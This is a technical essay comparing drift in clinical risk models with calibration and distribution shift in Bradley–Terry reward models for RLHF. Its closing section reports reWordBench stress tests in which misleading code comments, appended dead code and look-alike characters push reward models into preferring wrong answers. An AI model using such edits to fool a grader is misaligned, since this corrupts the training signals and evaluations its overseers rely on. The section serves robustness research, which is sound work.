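A model's ranking can get worse for reasons that have little to do with a changing population. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty*, studied 966 cancer patients at a hospital in Beijing. Their model identifies patients who find it hard to understand their illness or foresee its course. Its c-statistic was 0.763 on the patients used to fit it, 0.724 on other patients from the same development group, and 0.663 on a separate group from a different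 period, where its probabilities were also wrong. The first drop involved no change of period and is what one would expect from overfitting. The second could be chance, since the last group had only 290 patients and the 95% confidence interval for its c-statistic ran from 0.58 to 0.74.

A model that ranks patients well for the wrong reasons is more worrying. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep learning model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. The c-statistic fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex and other personal characteristics. It fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when they also matched on hospital factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the request. The model had apparently learned who gets which scan, and very little about fractures. Its ranking could become much less accurate in a hospital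 that uses its scanners differently.

### Do diagnostic models keep their ranking better?

If van Amsterdam is right, discrimination should vary less for diagnostic models than for prognostic ones. To test this, he turned to the Tufts PACE registry, a database of prediction models for cardiovascular disease. Diagnostic models are scarce in it. *Tufts PACE Clinical Predictive Model Registry* counted 1,083 models up to 2015, of which only 23 were diagnostic. A 2021 review by Wessler and colleagues, whose data are available through the registry, covered 2,030 tests of 1,382 models on outside data. Van Amsterdam reanalysed the 1,170 tests that had a c-statistic for both the original and the new data. For each one he calculated

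δ = (new c-statistic − original c-statistic) / (original c-statistic − 0.5),

which is the change as a share of the original margin over guessing. A fall from 0.76 to 0.64, for example, gives a δ of −0.46.

The variance of δ was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). He expected a difference in this direction, but the evidence is thin because only 16 of the tests concerned diagnostic models, of which there were only 11. Variance also measures how much the changes differ from one another, not their average size, so it would be zero if every diagnostic model had lost exactly a fifth of its margin.

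The formula also magnifies changes in models that started weak. A drop of 0.05 counts as 25% for a model that started at 0.70 but only 12.5% for one that started at 0.90. If the prognostic models tended to start lower, this would explain part of the difference. Van Amsterdam also could not test the other half of his theory, that prognostic models keep their calibration better, because the review had no numerical data on calibration.

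Diagnostic models can rank patients less well in some places than in others. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. Every model ranked patients better at specialist cancer centres, where 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, than at other centres, where 10% did. The c-statistics ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the specialist centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

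### When doctors act on the predictions

The population changes discussed so far had causes unrelated to the model. But doctors use risk models to prevent bad outcomes, and when they succeed, the predictions stop matching what happens. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can then observe what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment.

When doctors use a model's predictions to decide whom to treat, the treatment can damage the model's ranking as well as its calibration. Suppose 1,000 patients have a risk of 30% and another 1,000 have a risk of 20%, and a model predicts both correctly. Doctors then give everyone with a predicted risk above 25% a treatment that halves the risk. Now 150 patients in the first group have the outcome, compared with 200 in the second. The c-statistic falls from 0.57 to 0.46, worse than guessing, even though the model correctly identified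 who needed treatment. Better anaesthesia can help patients at every level of risk, but a treatment that depends on the score changes outcomes only for patients above the threshold.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. The models predicted death or kidney injury in the first five days. The researchers found that using such models could impair their later performance and that of other models, which rely on data from the same patients.

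Similar concerns apply to T-MACS, a model that emergency departments in Greater Manchester use for patients with chest pain. It classes patients as very low risk if their probability of acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, is below 2%, and doctors can consider sending them home. In *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021) planned to check the model on about 14,000 visits. They expected its performance to decline, partly because using it changes the mix of patients and the links between predictors and outcomes.

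The claim that ranking outlasts calibration holds best for a model that stays in one health system while care improves for most patients, which is the situation the long follow-up studies mostly describe. In a new hospital or country, calibration usually worsens first, but the ranking often gets worse too. Past stability is also a poor predictor of future stability once doctors begin to treat patients because of their scores, since treatment then changes outcomes most for the patients with the highest scores.

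## What fixes a reward model's absolute scores, and which uses depend on them?

Researchers showed that EuroSCORE had drifted by comparing predicted deaths with actual deaths. Nobody can check a reward score of 3 this way, because a single score does not predict anything countable. Only the gap between two scores for the same prompt does, by predicting how often raters will prefer one response to the other. The scores for a prompt can drift separately in level (a common offset), spread (the size of the gaps) and order.

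### Comparisons do not fix the level

For a prompt x with a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice is σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)). Training minimises

loss = average of −ln σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)).

The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt, so it does not depend on their level.

| Change to the scores | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Predicted chance that raters prefer A |
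|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Add 5 to both | 7 | 6 | 1 | 73% |
| Double both | 4 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the added constant can be different for every prompt. A developer could add 5 to the scores of all answers to a question about South Africa's president and subtract 40 from the scores of all poems about autumn. The loss would stay the same, as would the difference in score between any two responses to the same prompt.

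Statisticians who fit a Bradley–Terry model to a single set of items usually choose the overall level of the scores by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to add up to zero. A reward model has a separate free constant for every prompt, and the standard loss does not constrain any of them. The level of each prompt's scores therefore depends on the network's initial weights and on side effects of training.

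Preference data can, however, fix the gaps between scores. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if any scores reproduce the raters' preference probabilities exactly, they are unique up to an added constant. Such scores exist only if the preferences are consistent with one another. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, both gaps are 1, so A must lead C by 2 and win 88% of the time. If A actually beats C only 73% of the time, no scores fit all three pairs, and training can only approximate them.

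Matched case-control studies in medicine have a similar problem. They pair each patient who has a disease with a similar person who does not. Such a study can estimate how much smoking multiplies the odds of the disease, but it cannot give a smoker's absolute risk without data on how common the disease is in the population. Comparisons between responses contain no equivalent figure that would fix a reward model's absolute scores.

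### Disagreement between raters fixes the spread

Doubling the scores changed the predicted probability from 73% to 88%, and raters' choices can show which figure is right. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the average loss is 0.61 for a gap of 0.5, 0.58 for a gap of 1 and 0.67 for a gap of 2, so the best gap is about 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this works in general because minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the raters' labels and the predicted probabilities. Training therefore moves the predicted win rates towards the observed ones.

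No observed outcome fixes the level of a reward model's scores, but outcomes do partly fix their spread. These outcomes are raters' choices, which determine the gaps between scores much as deaths determine the calibration slope of a clinical risk model.

But they only do this if raters sometimes disagree. Many datasets have a single label for each pair, and a large network may be able to score the preferred response higher in every training pair. Doubling all the scores then always reduces the loss. For one pair, the loss falls from 0.31 when the gap between the two scores is 1 to 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.02 at a gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8. No finite spread is best, so the actual spread depends on when the developers stop training and whether they penalise large gaps. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) calls this a common failure of Bradley–Terry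 reward models and adds such a penalty.

The reward gap between two responses is hard to estimate when nearly all raters prefer the same one, even if there are many raters. A 99% preference implies a gap of 4.6 and a 99.9% preference implies a gap of 6.9, but telling the two apart takes thousands of labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) concludes that developers should compare responses fairly close in reward.

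The gap also measures how consistently raters choose, not how much the choice matters. It should be large when two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, because almost everyone prefers the correct one. If raters split 60 to 40 over two pieces of medical advice, the gap should be only 0.4, even if one is dangerous.

This can affect the order too. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer a short answer and 40% badly need a long one. The short answer wins most comparisons and gets the higher score, although the long one may do more good overall. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues. The proof shows that when preferences depend on something the reward model cannot observe, such as who the rater is, the best-fitting scores rank responses by their average chance of winning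 a comparison rather than by their average value.

### Two meanings of calibration

How well do the gaps of actual reward models match the outcomes? Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested the Bradley–Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues. They used the prompts with one right response and three wrong ones. To turn four scores into probabilities, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options:

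P(response i is best) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄)).

The paper's formula omits the exponentials, presumably as shorthand, since raw scores can be negative. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Thies and colleagues then calculated the ECE by comparing these probabilities with the benchmark's right answers. Adding a constant to all four scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this again tests the scores' order and spread, not their level.

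Reward models with a low ECE also tended to be accurate. The correlation was strong overall, but strongest for safety and for recognising off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that an answer can be more or less safe or relevant, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong, so the size of the gap between two answers' scores is less informative in mathematics.

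Accuracy and calibration should be somewhat correlated, because if two reward models have the same spread of scores, the one that picks the right response less often is more overconfident. But rescaling all the scores changes the ECE without changing the accuracy, so accuracy can't substitute for a measure of calibration. The test also measures agreement with a benchmark's right answers, whereas Bradley–Terry training fits the model to raters' preferences. A model that correctly predicts that 30% of raters will prefer a wrong answer would look badly calibrated on a benchmark that always counts that answer as wrong.

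*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) uses "calibrated" in another sense. There, a response's calibrated reward is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that the response outscores, counting ties as half. A response that outscores 80 of 100 reference responses has a calibrated reward of 0.8, whether its raw score is 3 or 300. The calibrated reward keeps the order of the responses but discards the level and spread of their scores. Any strictly increasing transformation of the raw scores leaves it unchanged.

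Balashankar and colleagues call a reward model miscalibrated if its scores do not rise in a straight line with these ranks. They scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts from a helpfulness dataset. For most prompts, the scores were far from a straight line, and the shape varied enough that the same difference in rank can correspond to very different score gaps on different prompts. This does not mean that the predicted preference probabilities were wrong. If 90 of the 100 responses are about equally good and 10 are terrible, a model with perfect pairwise calibration fails this test because it gives the 90 nearly equal scores.

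### Which uses need order, spread or level

Whether drift in the scores matters depends on what developers do with them.

| Use | Order within a prompt | Spread | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Training with a KL penalty | Needed | Needed | Cancels in theory |
| Training with group-normalised scores | Needed | Only the relative sizes of gaps within a prompt | Not needed |
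| Adding the scores of several reward models | Needed | Must be comparable between models | Not needed |
| Taking the minimum or median of several reward models | Needed | Must be comparable between models | Must be comparable between models |
| Thresholds and comparisons across prompts | Needed | Must be comparable between prompts | Must be comparable between prompts |

Best-of-N keeps the response with the highest score, so it uses only the order of responses to the same prompt.

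RLHF with a KL penalty also uses the gaps. The policy that maximises average reward minus τ × KL has a known formula:

policy(y | x) ∝ reference policy(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / τ).

The sign ∝ means that the probabilities are then scaled to add up to 1. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, their scores are 2 and 1, and τ = 1, the optimal policy writes A 73% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores multiplies both terms by e⁵, but the scaling cancels that factor, so the level of the scores has no effect. Doubling both scores or halving τ raises the share of A to 88%.

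A developer can therefore compensate for a uniform change in spread by changing τ in proportion, but no single τ works if the spread is right for some prompts and wrong for others. At τ = 0.5, a gap of 1 leads the optimal policy to write A 88% of the time. On another prompt where the reward model exaggerates this gap threefold, the policy writes A 99.8% of the time.

Balashankar and colleagues avoid the problem by training on the calibrated reward, which has the same distribution for every prompt. They estimated it from 100 reference responses per prompt, which puts all the estimates for a prompt within 0.14 of the exact values with 95% probability. At a given KL divergence, their policies had higher win rates against the reference policy than policies trained with other leading methods for helpfulness and harmlessness, and about equal win rates for summaries. The judge was a larger reward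 model that matches human preferences only about 77% of the time. Still, discarding the spread of the raw scores did no visible harm, which suggests that the gaps between them held little reliable information beyond the order.

The formula describes the best possible policy, which a training algorithm may not reach. In theory, the level also cancels during training. For one prompt, the gradient of the average reward is the sum of r(y) × ∇policy(y) over all responses y. Here ∇policy(y) is the change in the probability of y as the network's weights change. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, these changes add up to 0, so adding a constant to every r(y) doesn't change the gradient. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, use this to rewrite the gradient using only differences between scores.

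Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, trains a value function alongside the policy to predict the reward, so that training can raise the probability of responses that score higher than predicted. The value function has to learn the arbitrary level of the scores for each prompt, and any errors it makes affect the policy. Wu and colleagues point out that two reward models with identical information about preferences can therefore lead PPO to different policies. Their algorithm, P3O, draws two responses to each prompt and uses only the difference between their scores. It achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO, but it also differs from PPO in other ways, so removing the level may not explain the whole improvement.

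Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works without a value function. As *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) describes, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, as do scores of 101, 102, 103 and 104, or 10, 20, 30 and 40. This protects training from drift that adds the same amount to every score for a prompt or multiplies them all by the same positive factor.

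The relative sizes of the gaps still matter, because scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 become −0.8, −0.6, −0.3 and 1.7. But the division also magnifies small gaps, and if those gaps are noise, the policy learns noise. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 again become −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, so four responses with nearly identical scores affect training as strongly as four with very different scores.

### Combining several reward models

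Developers often add up several rewards, for example one for helpfulness and one for safety. Adding a constant to either reward does not change which response has the higher total, but changing the spread of one can. Suppose response A scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and response B scores 1 and 2. A has the higher total, 4 to 3. If the safety scores triple, B has the higher total, 7 to 6, even though each reward model still ranks the two responses in the same order.

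*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into computer programs, describes the same danger in GRPO. If developers add the rewards and then normalise the total, the reward with the largest variance can dominate.

Normalising the total also removes distinctions. If one response in a group of two meets no criteria and the other meets one, normalisation turns their totals of 0 and 1 into −1 and 1. The normalised scores would be the same if the better response had met two criteria. *GDPO* (2026) therefore normalises each reward within the group before adding them. In its experiments, this preserved many more distinctions and prevented a training collapse that occurred with GRPO on mathematical reasoning.

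Some developers train several reward models on the same preferences and use the lowest score, so that one low score can block a bad response. With this method, the absolute level of each model's scores matters even for a single prompt. In this invented example, the third model scores B higher and the other two score A higher.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest score | Model 3 after adding 5 | New lowest score |
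|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Response B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Originally B has the higher minimum, because the third model gives A a low score. Adding 5 to both of the third model's scores does not change its preference, but A now has the higher minimum and the third model no longer affects the result. The mean avoids this problem, since A leads by a third of a point both times. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that medians and minimums are meaningless unless the models' scores share a level, so they add a term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

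They also note that the problem does not arise for reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a text is toxic or whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. Such a model predicts an observed outcome, as a clinical risk model does, so its scores have a definite level.

### Thresholds and comparisons across prompts

A developer might show a response only if its score is above 3, and otherwise pass the question to a stronger model or a person. Doctors use risk models this way, but it requires a score of 3 to mean the same thing for every prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley–Terry score has no probabilistic meaning and that such uses need an extra step to convert scores into calibrated probabilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also says it is difficult to set a trustworthy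 threshold for accepting a response.

Average rewards can also mislead when the mix of prompts changes. A developer can safely compare the averages of two policies that answer the same prompts equally often, because each prompt's constant adds the same amount to both. But if a company tracks its chatbot's average reward from month to month, the average may fall simply because users have begun to ask about topics that the reward model scores lower.

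Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, measured how much the scale of Bradley–Terry scores can differ between prompts. An AI judge compared documents that a search system had found for the same query, and the researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores separately for each query. The judge then answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answers the query. These questions were the same for every query, so the answers provided a common scale. Converting the scores to this scale meant multiplying them by a factor that ranged from 0.86 to 2.72 for the middle 90% of queries, so the same gap between two scores could be about three times as large on the common scale for one query as for another.

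Treating the original scores as predictions of the judge's yes-or-no answers gave an ECE of 0.371, compared with 0.017 on the common scale. The common scale also raised the correlation between a query's average score and the average grade from human annotators from 0.54 to 0.80. The order of the documents within each query did not change, so knowing that order perfectly would not have prevented the errors across queries.

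These were separate sets of scores, each with its own arbitrary level. A reward model scores every prompt with one network, which may keep the levels of similar prompts closer together. The figures show how large the problem can become when nothing links the levels of different prompts, so they may overstate it for reward models.

### Why training with an accurate reward model can be slow

Even a reward model that ranks responses perfectly can be of little use for training if their scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the scores among the responses that the policy writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. Adding a constant to every score does not change it, but doubling every score makes it four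 times as large.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. This is because when nearly all of a policy's responses have the same score, changing their probabilities barely affects the average score, so the gradient is close to zero. The proof also shows that the gradient cannot grow quickly during training. The result holds for both the true reward and the learned one, and it does not depend on the reward model's accuracy.

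Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with 100% accuracy can train a policy very slowly, and that one with accuracy close to zero can train it quickly. Their proof is for a simplified policy in which training can adjust the probability of each response separately. The accurate model might give the policy's usual responses scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, all in the right order, and give much higher and lower scores only to responses that the policy almost never writes. The inaccurate model might score one good response far above the rest, so that the policy learns to write it, but get the order of all the others wrong.

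They then tested the idea with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and used it to label the preferences. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also compressed the true reward, which shrank the gaps between scores but kept their order.

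| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned only from UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The researchers first put all the rewards on the same overall scale, so shrinking every score by the same factor would have had no effect. The compressed reward must therefore have had small score gaps specifically among the responses the policy tends to write.

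Training with the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training with one learned reward model worked better than training with the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

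The negative figure for accuracy does not establish a general rule, because the comparison covers only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be perfectly accurate and slow. They note that the relationship between accuracy and improvement depends on which models are compared. High variance alone does not ensure that the true reward improves either. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

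Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. In the same experiment, which reward model raised the true reward most depended on the starting policy. A reward model that separates a weak policy's answers well may give nearly equal scores to all of a stronger policy's answers. The spread of its scores can then be too small for efficient training, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

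### Which drift does harm

In the long clinical studies, the drift was usually in the level of risk, which mattered because doctors treat patients whose risk is above a threshold. The same drift is mostly harmless in a reward model. Suppose a reward model scores every answer about tax law 3 points lower than comparable answers on other subjects. Best-of-N still picks the same answers, and the optimal policy under a KL penalty is the same. The offset does harm if a developer rejects all answers that score below 0, because this discards good answers about tax law. It also does harm if a developer compares answers about tax law with answers on other subjects, or takes the minimum over several reward models that do not share the offset.

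Drift in the spread of scores is harmless for best-of-N but can be serious in training. If all gaps between scores grow by the same factor, changing τ corrects this. If the gaps grow on some prompts and shrink on others, the policy changes too much on the prompts where they grow and too little where they shrink. This uneven drift can also change the combined ranking from several reward models, even when each model's own ranking stays the same.

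If a reward model's ranking of responses gets worse, every use of the model suffers, and shifting or rescaling the scores cannot repair the ranking. The average score gives little warning of this problem. Two reward models can learn the same preferences equally well and still have different average scores. When a single model's average score changes, the prompts or the responses must have changed, but its ranking may be as good as before or much worse. Finding out which requires new comparisons between responses.

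## What happens to accuracy and calibration when prompts or responses change?

In medicine, a risk model often loses calibration because the outcome becomes more or less common. This cannot happen with pairs of responses. *RewardUQ* points out that a labelled pair has no positive or negative class, because swapping the two responses reverses the label. If each pair is counted once in each order, the first response is preferred in exactly half of the cases in any dataset. A change in baseline risk has no equivalent either, because only the difference between the two scores matters.

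If prompts or responses change but raters would still judge any given pair as before, the change is a case-mix shift. By van Amsterdam's theorem, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under such a shift, while its discrimination can rise or fall. A well-calibrated reward model should therefore keep its pairwise calibration but may lose accuracy, the reverse of the usual clinical pattern. This prediction about reward models is an inference from the clinical theory, not a published theorem.

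For example, half of the original pairs might have a score gap of 2.2 and half a gap of 0.4. Raters agree with the reward model on 90% of the first half and 60% of the second, exactly as the gaps imply, so its accuracy is 75%. Then a new language model writes responses so similar that every gap is 0.4. Accuracy falls to 60%, but only because the pairs are harder. The predicted probability is also 60%, so calibration is still perfect.

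The accuracy of a perfectly calibrated reward model equals its average confidence. Comparing the two helps distinguish harder pairs from a worse ranking, much as the expected c-statistic does for a clinical model. If both fall together, the new pairs may be closer in quality. If only accuracy falls, the reward model is making more mistakes with no drop in average confidence.

### When the prediction should fail

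The argument requires a reward model that is well calibrated for every kind of pair, and few are likely to be. Suppose a model predicts that raters will agree with it on 90% of pairs whose scores differ by 2.2. The prediction is right for everyday questions, but raters agree on only 75% of the pairs about legal questions. If one in ten of these pairs is legal, overall agreement is 88.5%, 1.5 percentage points below the prediction. If half are legal, agreement is 82.5% and the error is 7.5 points, even though neither the reward model nor the raters have changed.

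The theorem does not cover new pairs that are unlike anything in the training data, and results from ordinary classifiers are discouraging. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration got worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly held up.

Finally, new raters may have different standards. If they care more about brevity than the old raters did, or disagree in different proportions, P(Y|X) changes and the old probabilities are wrong. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) considers reward models that each give one response a probability of 1. When 70% of raters prefer response A, a single such model has a squared error of at least 0.09, but a mixture of models can give A a probability of 0.7. In many cases, mixtures of only two to four models were noticeably better calibrated on new prompts than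 a single model. But a mixture fitted to a 70–30 split would also be wrong for raters who split 40–60.

### Translated prompts and responses

The most direct test is an early one on a single small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. LeVine and colleagues used a dataset in which people had compared two summaries (the responses) of the same text (the prompt). The researchers machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original preference labels.

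| What they translated | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Texts only | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

The last column is the sum of the two before it and gives an upper limit on average confidence, which can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE. Average confidence reaches this limit if the model is overconfident in every bin. LeVine and colleagues describe overconfidence, so the true values are probably close to the limits shown.

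The reward model was already poorly calibrated in English, so the experiment does not meet the prediction's main condition. Translating the summaries worsened both accuracy and calibration. Accuracy lost about 30% of its margin over guessing, compared with 4% for the tooth-loss model over eight years. If average confidence was near its limit, it fell by only about one percentage point while accuracy fell by nearly seven. In that case, harder pairs explain little of the drop, and the model was mostly making more mistakes at nearly the same confidence.

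Translating only the texts lowered accuracy by two points and seems to have lowered confidence by about six, which improved calibration because the model had been overconfident. LeVine and colleagues call the improvement very slight and conclude that new prompts hardly affect calibration. But the same drop in confidence would have made a well-calibrated model underconfident.

The results were nearly the same in all three languages. With translated summaries and English texts, accuracy ranged from 65.2% in German to 66.4% in Spanish. LeVine and colleagues suggest that the underlying language model had learned connections between languages before it was trained on preferences. If so, accuracy could drop more for a language that is rare in the model's training data. Machine translation errors may also have made some preferred summaries worse than the rejected ones, which would lower the measured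 accuracy of even a perfect reward model.

### Random words

LeVine and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words, raising the probability of a change in steps. They repeated each test ten times. When each word had a 25% chance of being changed, one example contained the phrase "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not".

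Changing a few words in the summaries made accuracy fall faster than confidence, so the reward model became more overconfident. With many words changed, confidence also dropped sharply, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. Translation had about the same effect as a 15% chance of changing each word.

The good calibration on heavily damaged summaries is less impressive than it seems. LeVine and colleagues doubt that the original labels still hold there, and say they included these cases only to show the pattern at the extreme. If two summaries are both nonsense, the label is nearly random and no reward model can be right much more than half the time. A model that gives both summaries about the same score has a confidence of about 50%, so it is well calibrated but can't rank them.

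Random words in the texts being summarized had little effect on calibration. Even when the texts were completely random, accuracy fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected. The reward model was probably judging the summaries largely on their own, for example by how well they were written. The smaller drop in accuracy is not necessarily a strength, because checking whether a summary is faithful requires reading the text.

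### Detecting a shift from the scores

To detect unfamiliar pairs without new labels, LeVine and colleagues borrowed a measure from research on classifiers, the energy score:

energy = −ln(e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

The energy is low when at least one response in a pair has a high reward score. The idea is that a model tends to give higher outputs for inputs that resemble its training data, so unfamiliar pairs should have higher energy.

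The detector works moderately well, but it's too unreliable for checking pairs one at a time. A translated pair had higher energy than an original one 63% of the time when only the texts were in another language, 73% when only the summaries were, and 77% when both were. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, the detector misclassified about 71% of the other group when only the texts or only the summaries were in another language, and 60% when both were.

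Adding 5 to both scores lowers the energy by 5, so the detector responds to the level of the scores. Its success is evidence that absolute scores drifted under translation. When only the texts were in another language, the drift was detectable even though accuracy had fallen by just two points. But we can't tell from the energy score whether a drift in level is harmless or comes with a worse ranking.

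Confidence could be an alternative signal, since it depends only on the gap between the scores, but it detected the shift less well than the energy score did in the tests with random words.

### New datasets and new language models

Some developers do not train a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model itself on the comparisons, so that preferred responses become more probable. The trained model then implies a reward for any response:

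implicit reward = β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model),

where β is a fixed positive number. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared these implicit reward models with ordinary, explicit ones. They trained both kinds on one of three preference datasets and tested them on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. They measured accuracy but not calibration.

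Averaged over three language models and the three training datasets, explicit and implicit reward models were both right on about 77% of pairs from the dataset they were trained on. On the other datasets, the explicit models averaged 66% and the implicit ones 63.5%.

Some of the drop in accuracy occurs because certain datasets contain harder pairs or less consistent labels, not because the model ranks responses less well. The results for explicit reward models built on Gemma-2B, a small language model, are an example.

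| Training data | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

The model trained on UltraFeedback was three points less accurate on Arena, a set of chatbot conversations that users judged. A model trained on Arena did no better there, so the drop is probably because Arena's pairs are harder. On HH-RLHF, by contrast, the Arena model was only slightly better than guessing and 16 points less accurate than the model trained on HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF labels reflect harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so different labeling standards may explain part of that gap.

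Lin and colleagues also changed prompts and responses separately. In the test with new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same raters. In the test with new responses, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback but had another language model, Llama 3, answer them. The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one in both tests and in over 90% of the comparisons on the other datasets. The exceptions included Gemma-2B trained on Arena, where the implicit model was about a point ahead on two of the five datasets.

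A year later, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the result depends on the kind of shift. They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six small language models. The implicit reward models were less accurate than the other kind when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but at least as accurate when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

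This happens because the two models compute scores differently. An explicit reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of it, which can be similar for two sentences with the same meaning. An implicit model relies more on the probabilities of particular words, so training that raises the score of one response may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it.

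Razin and colleagues also rejected the rival explanation that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained a model to judge whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to the start. It was right on 99.3% of new pairs, though it could not produce a single valid route.

Changing the language model that writes the responses can also bias the scores. *CHARM* (2025) compared reward scores with human votes on Chatbot Arena and found that reward models overvalue responses from some language models. If this bias adds about the same amount to every response from one language model, the reward model can still rank those responses correctly among themselves, but it may rank them too high against responses from other models.

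### Changes that should preserve the order

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether reward models keep their rankings under changes that should not affect which response is better. They applied 28 such changes to pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and tested ten of the leading reward models of December 2024. These are some of the results for one of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

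| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Typing errors | 91% | 87% |
| Prompt and responses paraphrased | 91% | 75% |
| Letters replaced by near-identical characters | 90% | 59% |
| Answer formats of right and wrong maths solutions swapped | 95% | 73% |
| "Bad" in a comment after each line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| "Bad" after each line of the right program, "good" after each line of the wrong one | 93% | 22% |
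| Each program followed by a copy of the other, which never runs | 93% | 15% |

The misleading comments pushed eight of the ten models below 50% accuracy, which is worse than random guessing, and the extra code did the same to seven. With the misleading comments, the Skywork model preferred the wrong program in 78% of pairs, apparently because it followed the comments instead of the code. Recalibrating the scores cannot correct these wrong preferences.

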